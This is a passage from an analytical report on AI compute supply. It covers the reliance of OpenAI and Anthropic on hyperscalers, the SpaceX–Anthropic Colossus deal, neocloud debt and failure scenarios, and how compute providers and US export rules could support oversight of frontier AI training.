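| January 2025 | Microsoft replaces exclusivity with a right of first refusal on new capacity | Sign with CoreWeave in March, and later with Google and Oracle |
| October 2025 | Microsoft gives up the right of first refusal | Sign a $38 billion contract with Amazon within a week |
| April 2026 | Microsoft gives up its exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models to developers | Sell them through Amazon's cloud too |

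Under the right of first refusal, OpenAI could place a new order elsewhere only if Microsoft declined it. OpenAI's first contract with CoreWeave therefore depended on a hyperscaler's consent and would have failed the test of independence used here. CoreWeave did give OpenAI $350 million of its own shares, while Microsoft had never given OpenAI any of its shares.

In October 2025, in exchange for more independence from Microsoft, OpenAI committed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services, about eleven times the total value of its CoreWeave contracts. Microsoft also held a stake of about 27% in OpenAI after the company's restructuring.

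Microsoft was still by far OpenAI's biggest supplier in 2025. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, cites accounts obtained by the journalist Ed Zitron in which close to half of OpenAI's $34 billion of costs that year, about $16 billion, went to Microsoft. Roughly $2.6 billion of that would have been Microsoft's reported 20% share of OpenAI's revenue. The remaining $13 billion or so is over four fifths of the $16 billion that OpenAI spent on cloud compute, according to a separate report. The two reports may count costs differently, so the fraction is only a rough guide.

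OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. Its CoreWeave contracts average about $4 billion a year, or 8% of that. Crusoe's Abilene campus may account for a larger share of OpenAI's compute. If just over 700 MW is running there by December, as forecast, that would be 12% to 14% of the 5 to 6 GW that outside forecasters expect OpenAI to have. But Oracle owns the chips there, so OpenAI depends on Oracle for them even though the campus is Crusoe's.

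Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon and Google probably supply most of the rest, so hyperscalers likely still provide more than 80% of OpenAI's compute, counting Oracle as one of them. OpenAI can now play several hyperscalers off against one another, but neoclouds have contributed fairly little to that.

### Anthropic adds suppliers

Google invested in Anthropic in early 2023 and Amazon did so that September, and both also supplied chips. At the end of 2025, Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana held Trainium chips equivalent to about 500,000 H100s, perhaps half of Anthropic's total. In April, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) still named Google and Amazon as Anthropic's main suppliers.

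Anthropic's first big step outside the hyperscalers was a $50 billion plan with Fluidstack, announced in November 2025, for data centers in Texas and New York. Google guarantees some of Fluidstack's leases, so a hyperscaler's credit may support part of this capacity too. Within a week, Anthropic also agreed to buy $30 billion of capacity from Microsoft.

Anthropic added CoreWeave as a supplier in April 2026. Neither company's securities filings describe the contract, so its size is unknown. But unless Anthropic is one of the two customers that each account for more than 10% of CoreWeave's revenue, it paid CoreWeave less than $366 million in the third quarter, which is under 4% of Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure. Also in April, Anthropic signed far larger deals with its existing suppliers, for up to 5 GW of Amazon's chips and about 3.5 GW of Google's, according to inter.capital,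 an investment site.

*Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic's share prospectus lists commitments of at least $475 billion for cloud computing, including $389.9 billion to Amazon, Google, SpaceX and Microsoft. SpaceX's part is up to $120.5 billion, which leaves about $269 billion for the three hyperscalers. Parekh adds at least $160 billion for TPUs that Anthropic is getting from Broadcom, which makes them to Google's design.

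| Anthropic's commitments, October 2026 | Approximate value | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds | $269 billion | 42% |
| Google-designed TPUs from Broadcom | $160 billion | 25% |
| SpaceX | $120 billion | 19% |
| Other clouds, mainly Nscale and Lambda | $85 billion | 13% |

About two thirds of this spending is for hyperscalers' clouds or for chips designed by a hyperscaler. The table mixes minimums with maximums, and Anthropic has kept signing deals. By early November, its commitments of every kind had reached about $895.4 billion, according to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026).

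The neoclouds' 13% is also the least certain part. Anthropic warns investors that some suppliers need outside financing to buy chips, and may deliver late, charge more or not deliver at all if they can't get it. Nscale has promised only its "best efforts" to raise the money, and the yearly value of its contract is about 23 times its revenue. Another $34.9 billion of commitments to Lambda will end if Lambda doesn't secure a lease for the building.

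Amazon, Google and Microsoft are Anthropic's suppliers, competitors, investors and customers. Anthropic warns investors that the three companies could "prioritize their own compute needs" when chips are short, and could learn enough about its business to compete with it better.

Anthropic is trying to reduce its dependence on hyperscalers through a program called Anthropic Direct. Partners find the land and power and run the data centers, while Anthropic leases the chips inside. This resembles a neocloud with a single customer. It should protect Anthropic from a cloud provider that wants the capacity back, but Anthropic still depends on Google, which designs many of the chips.

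### How SpaceX came to rent out Colossus

SpaceX got the Colossus data centers when it bought xAI in February 2026, but use of xAI's Grok chatbot had fallen, according to The Next Web. Constantin notes that the mixed chips and slow connections at Colossus 1 also made it awkward for xAI, whose other two campuses were more than ten miles away. A customer that wanted Colossus 1 as a separate cluster could tolerate these problems more easily than xAI.

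Anthropic was badly short of capacity, and on 6 May it announced that it would take all of Colossus 1, with more than 300 MW and over 220,000 GPUs. By the time SpaceX published its final share prospectus in June, the deal had grown to about 325,000 GPUs and included part of Colossus 2. xAI was still using Colossus 2 too, including to train its next model, Grok 5, according to the prospectus passage quoted by Willison (2026).

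Either company could leave on 90 days' notice after the first three months. Musk wrote in May that SpaceX, not Anthropic, had asked for the short term. According to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), the US securities regulator asked SpaceX whether it should publish the contracts, and SpaceX replied that it didn't need to because its business did not substantially depend on them. It said it could easily give the capacity to other customers or use it for its own models, and that both sides were free to leave.

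Google signed a deal for SpaceX's compute in June. It already had about a quarter of the world's AI compute, but it told reporters that it needed "bridge capacity" because demand for its Gemini Enterprise product had exceeded expectations, according to Slashdot's *Google Will Pay SpaceX $920 Million Per Month For Compute*. Euronews (2026) notes that Google is a longtime investor in SpaceX and that five years earlier it supplied SpaceX with computing for the Starlink satellite service. Google is using SpaceX as a stopgap while it builds more of its own data centers.

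The business then grew quickly. In September, SpaceX's finance chief announced another contract, with an unnamed customer, worth $1.11 billion a month from December, according to The News International's *SpaceX landed its fourth billion-dollar AI customer* (2026). Anthropic expanded its agreements until the monthly payment at full delivery was about two and a half times the June figure. Musk says Google also wants more, according to Kowalski's late-November report, *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute* (2026).

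The October terms bind both sides for longer. Neither SpaceX nor Anthropic can give notice until January 2027 on one agreement and March 2027 on the other, so the earliest exits are in April and at the end of May.

### What if SpaceX gives notice?

Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, including $5.0 billion on short-term capacity. SpaceX earned almost exactly $5.0 billion from its largest customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic. About half of Anthropic's compute and infrastructure spending that quarter therefore probably went to SpaceX, which owns a competing lab.

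SpaceX accounted for a smaller share of Anthropic's computing power than of its compute spending, because short-term capacity costs more. At HSBC's estimate of $22 million to $50 million per megawatt-year, the $3.1 billion a month that Anthropic is due to pay SpaceX from December would buy 0.7 to 1.7 GW. If Anthropic has 5 to 6 GW by then, as outside forecasters expect, SpaceX would supply between an eighth and a third of it.

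Anthropic could not replace that much capacity in 90 days. CoreWeave took a year to switch on 1.1 GW for all its customers. Anthropic would have to limit customers' use of its models, postpone training, or both. When the contract was less than half its present size, PitchBook (2026) estimated that an emergency move off Colossus would cost $3 billion to $5 billion.

Anthropic would probably survive, though. It expects to pay its longer-term suppliers about $45.8 billion in the year to September 2027. That averages $11.5 billion a quarter, which is more than its entire compute bill, including SpaceX, for the third quarter of 2026. Much of the new capacity may arrive late in that period, so a notice in January could lead to a difficult few months, but Anthropic would still have more compute than almost anyone else.

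SpaceX would also suffer, because Anthropic accounted for 34.5% of its third-quarter revenue, more than the US government did (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue*). SpaceX's claim that it could easily find other customers was plausible in June. Finding new tenants for around a gigawatt at once would be harder, especially since SpaceX was cutting prices for small clusters by November.

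The notice period lets Anthropic leave if GPU rents fall, or threaten to leave until SpaceX lowers its price. If rents rise sharply, SpaceX can demand more or end the deal, which would leave Anthropic looking for GPUs when they are expensive. Unlike an ordinary landlord, SpaceX might also want the GPUs for itself, because a successful Grok model could make them worth more to SpaceX than Anthropic's rent.

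International Business Times UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026) reports that Musk has publicly criticised Anthropic's Claude models while SpaceX collects rent from Anthropic. His opinion of Anthropic hasn't stopped the arrangement so far, and SpaceX's need for the money is probably Anthropic's best protection against Musk ending it.

### More independent and also larger

PitchBook raised its score for Anthropic's "compute independence" from 5 to 8 after the SpaceX deal, reasoning that a contracted price is easier to analyse than a fluctuating one. This seems too generous, because easier analysis is useful to an investor but has little bearing on whether a supplier can take the chips away.

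A better argument for the deal is that it makes Anthropic less vulnerable to any one supplier. At the end of 2025, Amazon or Google could have held up most of Anthropic's growth by delaying its next cluster. No single company can do that as easily now that SpaceX, Microsoft and several neoclouds also supply chips. OpenAI has gained in the same way since Microsoft lost the right to take its new orders. A supplier has less reason to make unwelcome demands when it knows its customer can go elsewhere, even if the customer never leaves.

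Adding suppliers hasn't yet made compute cheaper. Anthropic spent 58 cents on compute for every dollar of revenue in the third quarter, up from 48 cents in the second, and blamed the cost of short-term capacity. In a shortage, an extra supplier is useful mainly because it has GPUs when the others have run out.

Anthropic can afford this because it has $131 billion on hand of the $141 billion it has raised, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). On the terms discussed earlier, that would cover the prepayments on about 9 GW. Few other labs could use the same suppliers to avoid the hyperscalers. Some of Anthropic's cash also came from two hyperscalers, Amazon and Google.

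Both labs are getting much larger, so they can become less dependent on hyperscalers while buying more from them. Suppose Anthropic goes from 1.4 GW, nearly all from hyperscalers, to 5.5 GW, with a fifth from SpaceX and a tenth from neoclouds. The hyperscalers' share would fall from almost 100% to 70%, making Anthropic less vulnerable to any one of them, but the capacity they supply would rise from 1.4 GW to nearly 3.9 GW.

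The same change could make it harder for a new lab to find GPUs. Anthropic's extra 4.1 GW is more than twice what CoreWeave had running for all its customers in September, and much of it is under contract for years. Some of it is existing capacity. Epoch AI notes that the leading labs may grow partly by buying out compute that others are using, citing Anthropic's deal for Colossus as its example.

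## What happens if a neocloud fails or is bought?

Leading labs could also take over existing capacity when a neocloud runs out of money. The chips would probably keep running, because lenders earn nothing from an idle cluster, but the next owner or tenant would most likely be a bigger company. No neocloud of CoreWeave's size has failed yet, so the best evidence comes from bond prices and the bitcoin miners that went bankrupt in 2022.

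### How a neocloud gets into trouble

A neocloud can sign contracts for far more work than it can deliver. QumulusAI, a small one, billed $6.7 million in the June quarter and later put its signed contracts at $523.4 million, according to Second Order by TKN's *Neoclouds Stack* (2026). At that quarter's billing rate, the contracts would take almost 20 years to fulfil. Finished buildings can also stop generating revenue. In November, work on electrical switchgear interrupted billing for the first 20 MW of a site at WhiteFiber, another small neocloud.

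Sometimes the customer fails first. Core Scientific, now CoreWeave's landlord, used to host mining machines for the crypto lender Celsius, which went bankrupt in July 2022 and didn't pay all of its power costs. Core Scientific was already struggling with a low bitcoin price, and it filed for bankruptcy that December. A neocloud that gets a quarter or more of its revenue from one AI lab faces a similar risk on a much larger scale.

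A company with good customers can still fail if it can't replace a loan that comes due. In October 2026 Nebius borrowed $3.5 billion from Citi for 364 days, at an interest margin that rises every 90 days, so it will want longer-term debt well before the loan comes due. Firmus, which had just failed to list its shares, owed up to $550 million in chip prepayments by December.

### A renewal at a lower price

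Suppose a neocloud buys 10,000 GB300 GPUs for $570 million, at the price per GPU that IREN paid Dell. It borrows the full amount at 9% for five years, but its customer signs for only three, at $4.50 an hour per GPU. The market price then falls by 57%. H100 rents fell that far between late 2023 and October 2025, according to SemiAnalysis figures cited by Feeley (2026), in *Are the Neoclouds Done?*

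The table uses the Lake Mariner rent and the Ward County electricity price from earlier.

| Per year | Years 1 to 3 | Years 4 and 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Price per GPU-hour | $4.50 | $1.94 |
| Revenue | $394 million | $170 million |
| Building rent and electricity | $47 million | $47 million |
| Loan payments | $142 million | $142 million |
| Left for staff, repairs and profit | $205 million | About −$20 million |

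After three years, the neocloud still owes about $259 million. If the chips' resale value fell as far as their rental price, they would be worth $245 million, so selling them wouldn't raise enough to repay the loan.

The result depends heavily on how much the neocloud borrowed. If it borrowed 80% of the price, it would have about $9 million a year left over, and the chips would be worth more than the debt. It could also survive on savings from the first three years, though companies growing this fast tend to spend that cash on the next cluster.

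In 2026 rents rose instead, even for old chips. The danger is more likely to come around 2030, when many of today's contracts end.

### What bond investors thought in autumn 2026

CoreWeave sold bonds in June at a yield of 9.675%. By mid-October they yielded about 15%, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026). CoreWeave's shares fell more than 25% in five trading days. In early November, a CoreWeave bond due in 2032 that pays 9.625% a year yielded over 16%, according to Owen's *What CoreWeave's 16% bond yield says about AI debt* (2026). A bond's yield rises as its price falls, and that yield implies a price of about 77 cents on the dollar.

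The average yield on bonds rated below investment grade was 8.41% in mid-October, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave’s High-Yield Bond Yield Reaches 15% as Borrowing Costs Rise* (2026). CoreWeave's bond yielded about 7.6 percentage points more. If investors expected to recover 40 cents on the dollar after a default, the extra yield would compensate them for an annual chance of default about 13 percentage points higher. Their estimate was probably lower, because nervous investors also want to be paid for uncertainty.

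Lender sentiment had also changed quickly. In June, Applied Digital raised $1.59 billion at 7%, down from 10% the previous November, for a data center that CoreWeave will use (Stan 2026, *CoreWeave borrowing costs drop from 10% to 7% in six months*). Sentiment that can shift this far in a few months is a poor guide to whether CoreWeave will be solvent in 2030. It still matters, because a company that borrows constantly can fail if lenders lose confidence for long enough.

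CoreWeave's management replied with its third-quarter results. Intrator called it a "breakout quarter" and said adjusted operating margins had reached double digits a quarter early. The backlog had grown by more than $28 billion in three months. The finance chief, Nitin Agrawal, said the pause on new unsecured debt would last through 2027 if yields stayed where they were.

CoreWeave expects at most $1.375 billion of adjusted operating income for all of 2026, but that measure leaves out share-based pay and interest, and its interest for the second and third quarters alone came to almost $1.5 billion. Martina Raveni, an analyst at the research firm GlobalData, says in Gibson's *Despite record AI growth, neoclouds’ finances are under pressure* (2026) that neoclouds also need tens of billions of dollars, mostly borrowed, to turn their backlogs into revenue. She warns that they may never deliver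 the work if lenders pull back.

CoreWeave planned to take out a loan backed by customer contracts. Early talks pointed to a yield of 7% to 7.5%, Dina reports, about half what its unsecured bonds paid. Lenders apparently trusted CoreWeave's customers much more than CoreWeave itself. If the company got into trouble, its shareholders and unsecured bondholders would probably lose money long before the lenders with a claim on its best contracts.

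### Will 80% of neoclouds lose their independence?

On 14 October 2026, the research firm Gartner predicted that more than 80% of neoclouds will stop operating independently by 2030 (Dina, 2026, *AI infrastructure spending*). *AI Infrastructure Faces $3.5T Impairment by 2030* (Hart, 2026) makes the forecast sound worse by reporting that these companies will cease operations altogether. A neocloud that sells itself to a competitor also stops operating independently, but its data centers stay open.

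Gartner's reasons are cost pressure and the lack of a business model that sets neoclouds apart. It calculates that owners of AI data centers need $8.5 trillion of revenue through 2030 to cover their spending and financing costs and earn a 12% return. It expects revenue of no more than $3.6 trillion, or 42% of that amount. Less than half of AI revenue would go to companies that own much of the infrastructure, because most AI-native providers own little of it.

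That last point is weaker than it looks, since those providers, Anthropic among them, pass much of their revenue on as rent.

The bigger gap is real, but it covers the whole industry, including hyperscalers with other profits to fall back on. The calculation also assumes that companies keep spending at the current pace, and a company can miss a 12% return without going bankrupt. So it is a good reason to expect trouble, but it can't produce a number like 80%, which is Gartner's judgement about neoclouds.

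The 80% forecast is plausible as a count of companies. Elon Musk puts the number of neoclouds at more than 200, so about 40 would be left. But it counts a company with 20 MW the same as CoreWeave, so it is a poor guide to how much capacity would change hands. In June, Gartner itself predicted that neoclouds would earn 20% of a $267 billion AI cloud market by 2030, according to Channel Dive. That is about $53 billion, four times the revenue CoreWeave expects in 2026. The two forecasts are consistent if a few large neoclouds end up with nearly all the business.

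Lambda and Nscale will provide an earlier test, because both are preparing to sell shares to the public. GlobalData expects mergers to speed up if those sales go badly.

### When customers become competitors

A hyperscaler can hurt a neocloud without breaking a contract, by building its own data centers and declining to renew. Google already describes the capacity it rents from SpaceX as a bridge, and Microsoft will have had about five years to replace IREN's 200 MW by the time their contract ends.

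Meta may also sell compute itself. Bloomberg reported in July 2026 that it was building a cloud business for its excess AI capacity, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Meta wants to rent out its spare AI compute*. Hale (2026) writes in *Meta reportedly wants to start its own cloud computing business* that the buyers could include startups and other hyperscalers. According to Сизов (2026), in *Meta прагне перетворити надлишкові потужності штучного інтелекту на гроші*, Meta would also sell access to AI models and had committed $182.9 billion to infrastructure by the end of March. Shares in several AI infrastructure companies fell on the news.

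If Meta rented out its spare GPUs, CoreWeave and Nebius would still collect what it owes them under take-or-pay contracts, but they would have trouble finding other customers. Meta can fund its data centers from advertising, so it could charge little more than the cost of running the GPUs, and a neocloud with loans at 9% can't match that price for long. But Meta has signed for about 1.6 GW from Crusoe, which suggests that it doesn't expect to have a lot of spare capacity for years.

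### Who gets the chips, the building and the grid connection?

An American neocloud in serious trouble would probably file for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a company keep operating while it reorganises or sells itself. Creditors can't seize anything without the court's permission.

If a neocloud fails, the lenders who financed its chips have first claim on them. Something similar happened at IREN in November 2022, when two of its subsidiaries defaulted on about $108 million of loans from NYDIG, secured by bitcoin mining machines. The machines were earning about $2 million a month, while the loan payments were $7 million. IREN unplugged them, kept its sites and power, and later filled the space with newer machines. NYDIG was left with a claim on the used machines and fought a long legal battle with IREN.

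GPU lenders are in a better position today because they usually have a claim on the customer's contract as well as on the GPUs. But the customer pays only while the cluster runs, so lenders would normally rather keep the operator in place, or bring in another one, than remove the racks and sell them.

If the neocloud rents its building, it has up to 210 days to decide whether to keep the lease, unless the landlord agrees to wait longer. It can usually transfer the lease to a buyer who can pay, even if the lease forbids transfers. If it gives up the lease, the landlord gets the building back, normally with the grid connection. At Lake Mariner, Google has guaranteed part of Fluidstack's rent, so if Fluidstack gave up its lease, Google would have to pay that part and would presumably want the space.

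Feeley argues that the value left in a failed neocloud will be in its powered sites, and the history of the Ward County site supports him. In 2023, Core Scientific transferred the unfinished site to Celsius for $14 million in cash and the settlement of claims between them, a package worth about $45 million. Both companies were bankrupt at the time. Ionic Digital then took over the site from Celsius, finished it, and leased it to Nscale. At $65 per kilowatt per month, the first 234 MW brings in about $15 million a month, so three months' rent roughly equals the 2023 price. Core Scientific also gave NYDIG about 27,000 mining machines to cancel a $38.6 million debt, and those machines would be close to worthless now.

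If a neocloud goes bankrupt, what happens to its customer depends partly on market rents. A bankrupt company can ask the court to let it drop a contract that loses money or earns too little. IREN's Microsoft contract pays about $7 million less per megawatt-year than a new five-year contract would probably have paid in August. If a neocloud with a similar 200 MW contract went bankrupt, a buyer could earn about $1.4 billion more a year by dropping the contract and finding a new tenant. The old customer could claim damages, but secured lenders would be paid first. They would also be paid before the customer got back any unused prepayment, unless it had negotiated security for that prepayment.

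If rents had fallen, the new owner would want to keep the contract and the customer would ask for a discount. A large lab could cope with either outcome because it has other suppliers. A small lab that has paid half the chip cost in advance might lose both its compute and the money to replace it.

### Who would buy, and would fewer companies own the big sites?

SpaceX is an obvious candidate to buy neoclouds, and it has raised $40 billion of debt for GPUs. *Neocloud market set for brutal consolidation, Elon Musk warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reports Musk's prediction of "guppy-level death and consolidation" among neoclouds and his claim that lenders had almost entirely cut off companies that depend on AI data centers for their revenue. That claim is exaggerated, since Nebius had just borrowed from Citi and CoreWeave was soon negotiating its new loan. Musk also competes with these companies and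 could buy them more cheaply if their owners panicked.

Hyperscalers and investment funds have been buying healthy companies too. In October 2025 a group including BlackRock, Nvidia, Microsoft and xAI agreed to pay $40 billion for Aligned Data Centers, which had more than 5 GW running or planned. Two months later, Google's parent Alphabet agreed to buy Intersect, a developer that builds power plants and data centers together, for $4.75 billion plus debt.

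Neoclouds also want to buy other companies, but CoreWeave's bid for Core Scientific shows the difficulty. CoreWeave wanted to own the sites it was renting and avoid paying more than $10 billion in future rent. In July 2025 it offered 0.1235 of its own shares for each Core Scientific share, which valued each Core Scientific share at $20.40 at the time. Two Seas Capital, a large Core Scientific shareholder, objected that the price was too low and that the deal left investors exposed to CoreWeave's volatile stock. Core Scientific's shareholders rejected the deal that October.

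They were probably right about the risk. CoreWeave's third-quarter loss of $1.27 a share implies about 558 million shares, so its November market value of $22.4 billion is roughly $40 a share. At that price, the offer would be worth about $5 a share. CoreWeave can't easily use shares that have fallen so far to buy other companies, and it is now cheap enough to be a target itself.

Smaller companies will find a wider range of buyers. Rumble, a video platform, agreed in November 2025 to buy Northern Data, a German GPU cloud with about 22,000 Nvidia chips. Bankrupt bitcoin miners are also still putting assets up for sale. Poolin, for example, listed more than $173 million of liabilities and planned a sale, according to Law360's *Crypto Miner Poolin Hits Ch. 11 After China Ban, Market Slump*.

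If a hyperscaler bought one large neocloud, worldwide ownership of chips wouldn't change much. If one of the five hyperscalers had bought CoreWeave at the end of 2025, the five companies' combined share would have risen from 71% to about 75%. The sale would affect a young lab much more, because the lab would lose one of the few large providers that can rent it GPUs without a hyperscaler's permission.

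Gigawatt campuses would probably go to fewer owners than neoclouds' other assets. Most of the gigawatt campuses that neoclouds own are unfinished, and at IREN's costs a buyer would need more than $40 billion to complete and equip one gigawatt. Only hyperscalers, the richest labs, SpaceX and large groups of investors could realistically pay that. An investment fund might own the building, but it would still need a tenant with excellent credit. A hyperscaler can also take over a failed neocloud's lease, which is less likely to attract a merger review than buying the company.

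## What do they change for the oversight of frontier AI?

Governments will want to know what runs in these data centers, whoever owns them. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips for weeks or months, and someone has to power them and bill for it. A building that uses as much electricity as a town is harder to hide than a copied dataset or algorithm. Akimitsu cites work by Sastry and colleagues on why this makes compute a good point of control. Outsiders can detect large clusters and count the chips, and suppliers can refuse to provide chips.

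### The 2024 proposal

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) details how companies that rent out compute could help oversee frontier AI. They would do roughly what banks do against money laundering. Banks check who their customers are, keep records, report suspicious transactions and can freeze accounts.

The provider would first identify the few customers with enough chips to train a frontier model. It could do this from its billing records alone, which customers can hardly falsify. The US reporting threshold at the time was 10²⁶ operations (single calculations), which Heim and colleagues estimated would take about 60,000 H100s running for 90 days.

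For these customers, the provider would check identities more thoroughly, including who ultimately owns the company. It would also ask what they plan to run and compare the answer with how the machines behave. A large training run keeps thousands of GPUs busy at a fairly constant rate, and they exchange data with one another in regular patterns but very little with the internet, while a model serving customers constantly exchanges data with the internet. If the customer's answer didn't match the machines' behavior, the provider would investigate, report the run to the government and, with the right legal authority, cut off access.

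Software can already do some of this sorting. In one dataset of over 3,000 computing jobs, classifiers identified the kind of AI model with 95% accuracy. But researchers had mostly generated such data themselves, and a 5% error rate is high if each error could lead to a report to a regulator. Providers also can't normally see a customer's code or data, so they couldn't confirm that a lab had run a particular safety test.

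President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI began to put part of the plan into practice. It required companies to report very large clusters. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to identify their foreign customers and report those customers' large training runs. It hadn't finalised the rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The number of sites that could host such a run has meanwhile grown. If each GB300 counts as two and a half H100s, 24,000 of them, drawing under 50 MW, could reach the 10²⁶ threshold in 90 days. The 104,000 that Nscale planned for Ward County could reach it in about three weeks.

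Most young labs would still fall below the threshold. Assuming the same efficiency, the reinforcement learning for Reflection's Beam used about a seventh of that amount, and Poolside's Laguna S 2.1 used about a fiftieth. Heim and colleagues wanted regulators to keep revising the threshold, because better algorithms let developers train a dangerous model with less compute.

### When several companies share one cluster

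The proposal assumes that one company owns and operates the data center. In Ward County, Ionic Digital owns the site, Nscale supplies the chips and Microsoft rents the whole cluster. If Microsoft then rented the cluster out to an AI lab, each company would know something different. The table lists what each would know, inferred from its role and from Heim and colleagues' findings on what providers can measure.

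| Company | Whom it knows | What it can measure | What it could shut down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ionic Digital, the landlord | Nscale | Electricity use | Power to the whole site |
| Nscale, the chip owner | Microsoft | Chips, hours, power and network traffic | The machines, or Microsoft's access to them |
| Microsoft, the reseller | The lab | What the lab rents, and probably whether it is training | The lab's account |
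| The lab | Its own staff and users | Everything, including code and data | A single training run or model |

Nscale might recognise a large training run without knowing which lab was behind it. Microsoft would know the lab but might depend on Nscale for some of the measurements. A reporting duty on "the compute provider" would therefore have to specify which company was responsible, or each could assume the other had filed the report.

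Even a landlord that sees only a building's electricity use might be able to infer something about the computing inside. Some classifiers trained only on power draw have been about as accurate as those with more data. It is much less clear whether this would work in a building with several customers, because the meter would combine their loads.

A company that can stop a training run may also lack the right or the motive to do so. A landlord that cut the power would stop every customer in the building and probably break its lease. A neocloud that reported its largest customer could lose a quarter or more of its revenue, including the payments that secure its loans. SpaceX, as Anthropic's landlord, has the opposite conflict of interest, because a report that stopped Anthropic's training would help xAI. Heim and colleagues worried mostly about providers and labs that are too close, and wanted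 extra outside checks on them.

More suppliers also give a developer more ways to split up a training run. It could use 24,000 GB300s for 30 days at each of three neoclouds, moving the partly trained model from one to the next, and each provider would record only a third of the threshold. Heim and colleagues suggest recording the rate of use as well as the total, since all three providers would see a cluster big enough to reach the threshold in 90 days. The providers would also have to share information, which would be hard to arrange among so many competitors.

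### Chinese companies renting restricted chips

The clearest evidence that oversight can miss compute comes from export controls. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, but until November 2026 Chinese companies could generally rent the same chips in other countries. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, describes several cases:

- INF Tech, a Shanghai startup, used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center to train models for finance and science.
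- Tencent signed a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese cloud provider in December 2025 for access to 15,000 B200s.
- Alibaba and ByteDance trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia.

Tan wrote in May 2026 that these arrangements were legal, and would have been legal even in an American data center. At least eleven state-linked Chinese organisations had also sought access to restricted US technology through clouds in other countries.

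Nobody knows how much US compute Chinese companies rent. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, started with the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025. She excluded chips in China, chips owned by companies that don't rent them out, and chips already used by American frontier labs. That left about 9 million that Chinese companies could conceivably rent. The deals journalists have reported add up to about 670,000, which she thinks is closer to the actual amount. This is not far below this report's earlier estimate of CoreWeave's whole fleet at the end of 2025, though some of the reported capacity may not be running yet.

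Smuggling seems to have supplied China with a similar amount of compute. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled through 2025, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. King says 670,000 rented chips would raise China's compute by about 60%, which implies a base of around 1.1 million without them. If Epoch's smuggled chips are added to that base, the rented chips would raise China's compute by just under 40%.

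People who want to restrict chip rental argue that it makes little sense to ban the sale of a chip but allow its use over the internet. Opponents reply that China could retaliate by restricting rare earth exports again, and that data centers in Southeast Asia might switch to Chinese chips to avoid the paperwork. American intelligence agencies may also learn something from Chinese developers' use of American clouds.

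Tan also reports the argument that individual deals are small, since 2,300 Blackwells are enough to fine-tune a frontier model but far too few to train one. That is true of frontier models, but a cluster of that size is still significant, because Arcee trained Trinity Large from scratch on slightly fewer chips.

### The law at the end of 2026

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls, has not treated cloud services as exports in opinions dating back to 2009, according to *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). Cloud companies have built their compliance systems on that understanding for nearly 20 years, as Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries’ Remote Access* (2026) points out.

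BIS can still attach conditions to chips that leave the country, as it did in January 2026 when it agreed to consider sales of Nvidia's H200 to China case by case. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires the exporter to certify that the buyer will screen remote users, and to list any from China, Russia, Iran and several other countries. The rule nevertheless keeps a presumption of denial for Chinese companies' data centers outside China.

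The much broader rule of November 2026 requires suppliers to have a licence for chips in data centers that provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives 19 November as the effective date, while Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) reports a 90-day delay, so some parts may start later.

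The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the final customer is. Companies with US headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction. So CoreWeave could probably equip its planned Indonesian capacity without a licence, while Nebius or Nscale would need one.

The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to BIS (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never seen that happen with a BIS rule. BIS staff will presumably still have to process the licences, and Tan notes that government auditors had already found them overstretched.

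BIS describes the rule as aimed at data centers in third countries, so it seems not to cover those in the United States. A Chinese company that loses its cluster in Malaysia might try to rent one in Texas. Tan thinks some Chinese companies probably rent in the United States already, but that most prefer other countries because the US government can't watch them as easily there. The Remote Access Security Act would cover data centers in both places by giving BIS clear authority over cloud access itself.

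| Measure | Status | What it asks of compute providers |
|---|---|---|
| Remote Access Security Act | Passed the House in January 2026; still in Congress in late July | Nothing until BIS writes rules, which could then require customer checks |
| Cloud Security Act | Introduced in June 2026 | Voluntary reports of suspected misuse by foreign adversaries |
| US remote-access rule | Issued in November 2026 | Licences for chips in foreign data centers with significant Chinese use |
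| EU energy reporting | First reports due in May 2024 | Energy and data-traffic figures from data centers of 500 kW or more |
| EU AI Act | In force | No report on customers' training runs; developers notify regulators themselves |

Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) is the source for the first bill's July status, and IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026) is the source for the summary of the second.

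The Senate version of the Remote Access Security Act covers only customers who rent the bare machines. IAPS warns that a restricted company could get around it by using a managed service, in which the cloud provider runs the training software for the customer. Several neoclouds now sell such services. The House version appears to cover even ordinary software subscriptions, which could let BIS control access to AI models as well as chips.

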